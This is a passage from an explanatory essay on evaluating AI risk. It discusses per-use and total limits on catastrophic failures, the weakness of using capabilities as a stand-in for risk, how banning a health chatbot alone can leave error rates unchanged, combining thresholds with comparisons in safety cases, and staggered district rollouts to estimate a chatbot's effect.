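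Absolute limits need a denominator too. Even a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion messages would allow one a day if people sent a billion messages a day. A useful limit for AI would therefore have to cap both the rate per use and the total over a period.

A numerical limit on catastrophic AI risk would also require an estimate of that risk, and this is where AI is furthest behind aviation. Aviation engineers can test parts and draw on decades of flight records. AI companies mostly set limits on what a model can do and treat its capabilities as a stand-in for risk, which leaves out how many people would misuse it and what else might stop them. Until the estimates improve, a numerical limit would be hard to enforce, although bans on specific outputs are easier to check.

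Limits can also backfire if they apply only to the new option. Suppose a regulator allows at most 10 serious errors per 1,000 health questions. The chatbot exceeds this limit, but so do web search and no advice. If the regulator bans the chatbot in region A and does nothing else, the rate stays at 24.1. The existing situation is unacceptable under this limit, which is a better argument for expanding the nurse line than for banning the chatbot alone.

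An assessment can combine fixed limits with comparisons. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, which covers the AI system for scoring contract bids, uses a comparison with the human process as its main argument and a fixed threshold as support. For health advice, the service could instead apply the limit first, ruling out any chatbot that ever gives instructions for suicide in testing, and then compare the remaining ones with what people do now.

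### When no world without AI is left

The last objection is that nobody can know what would have happened without a technology that everyone uses. Nautilus' *AI Might Not Harm Us in the Way You Think* reports that a comparison group that hasn't been exposed to chatbots would now be difficult to find. Gilbert, a researcher who studies how people hand mental work to tools, adds that denying people a technology in a long-term trial would be "unethical". Even people who avoid chatbots read websites written partly with chatbots and have colleagues who use them.

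It is hard to establish what AI has done to society, such as whether it has made a generation of students think less clearly, because neither a survey nor a two-week trial can show what would have happened without AI. Researchers can still use records from before 2022 or compare places that adopted AI at different times, but they should expect wide ranges of estimates, and some questions may never get a good answer.

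However, most decisions don't require a comparison with a world without AI. The health service only has to compare its region with and without one chatbot, given that people already have others. It could introduce the chatbot in randomly chosen districts first and compare hospital admissions there with those in the other districts for a few months, without taking away anything people already use. Its decision depends on whether the share of questions that would have gone to a nurse is above or below a single threshold, so a rough estimate can be enough. If surveys put that share anywhere between 10% and 25%, the chatbot reduces errors on existing questions throughout the range. If they put it between 30% and 50%, the service doesn't know whether the chatbot would help, and it should say so.
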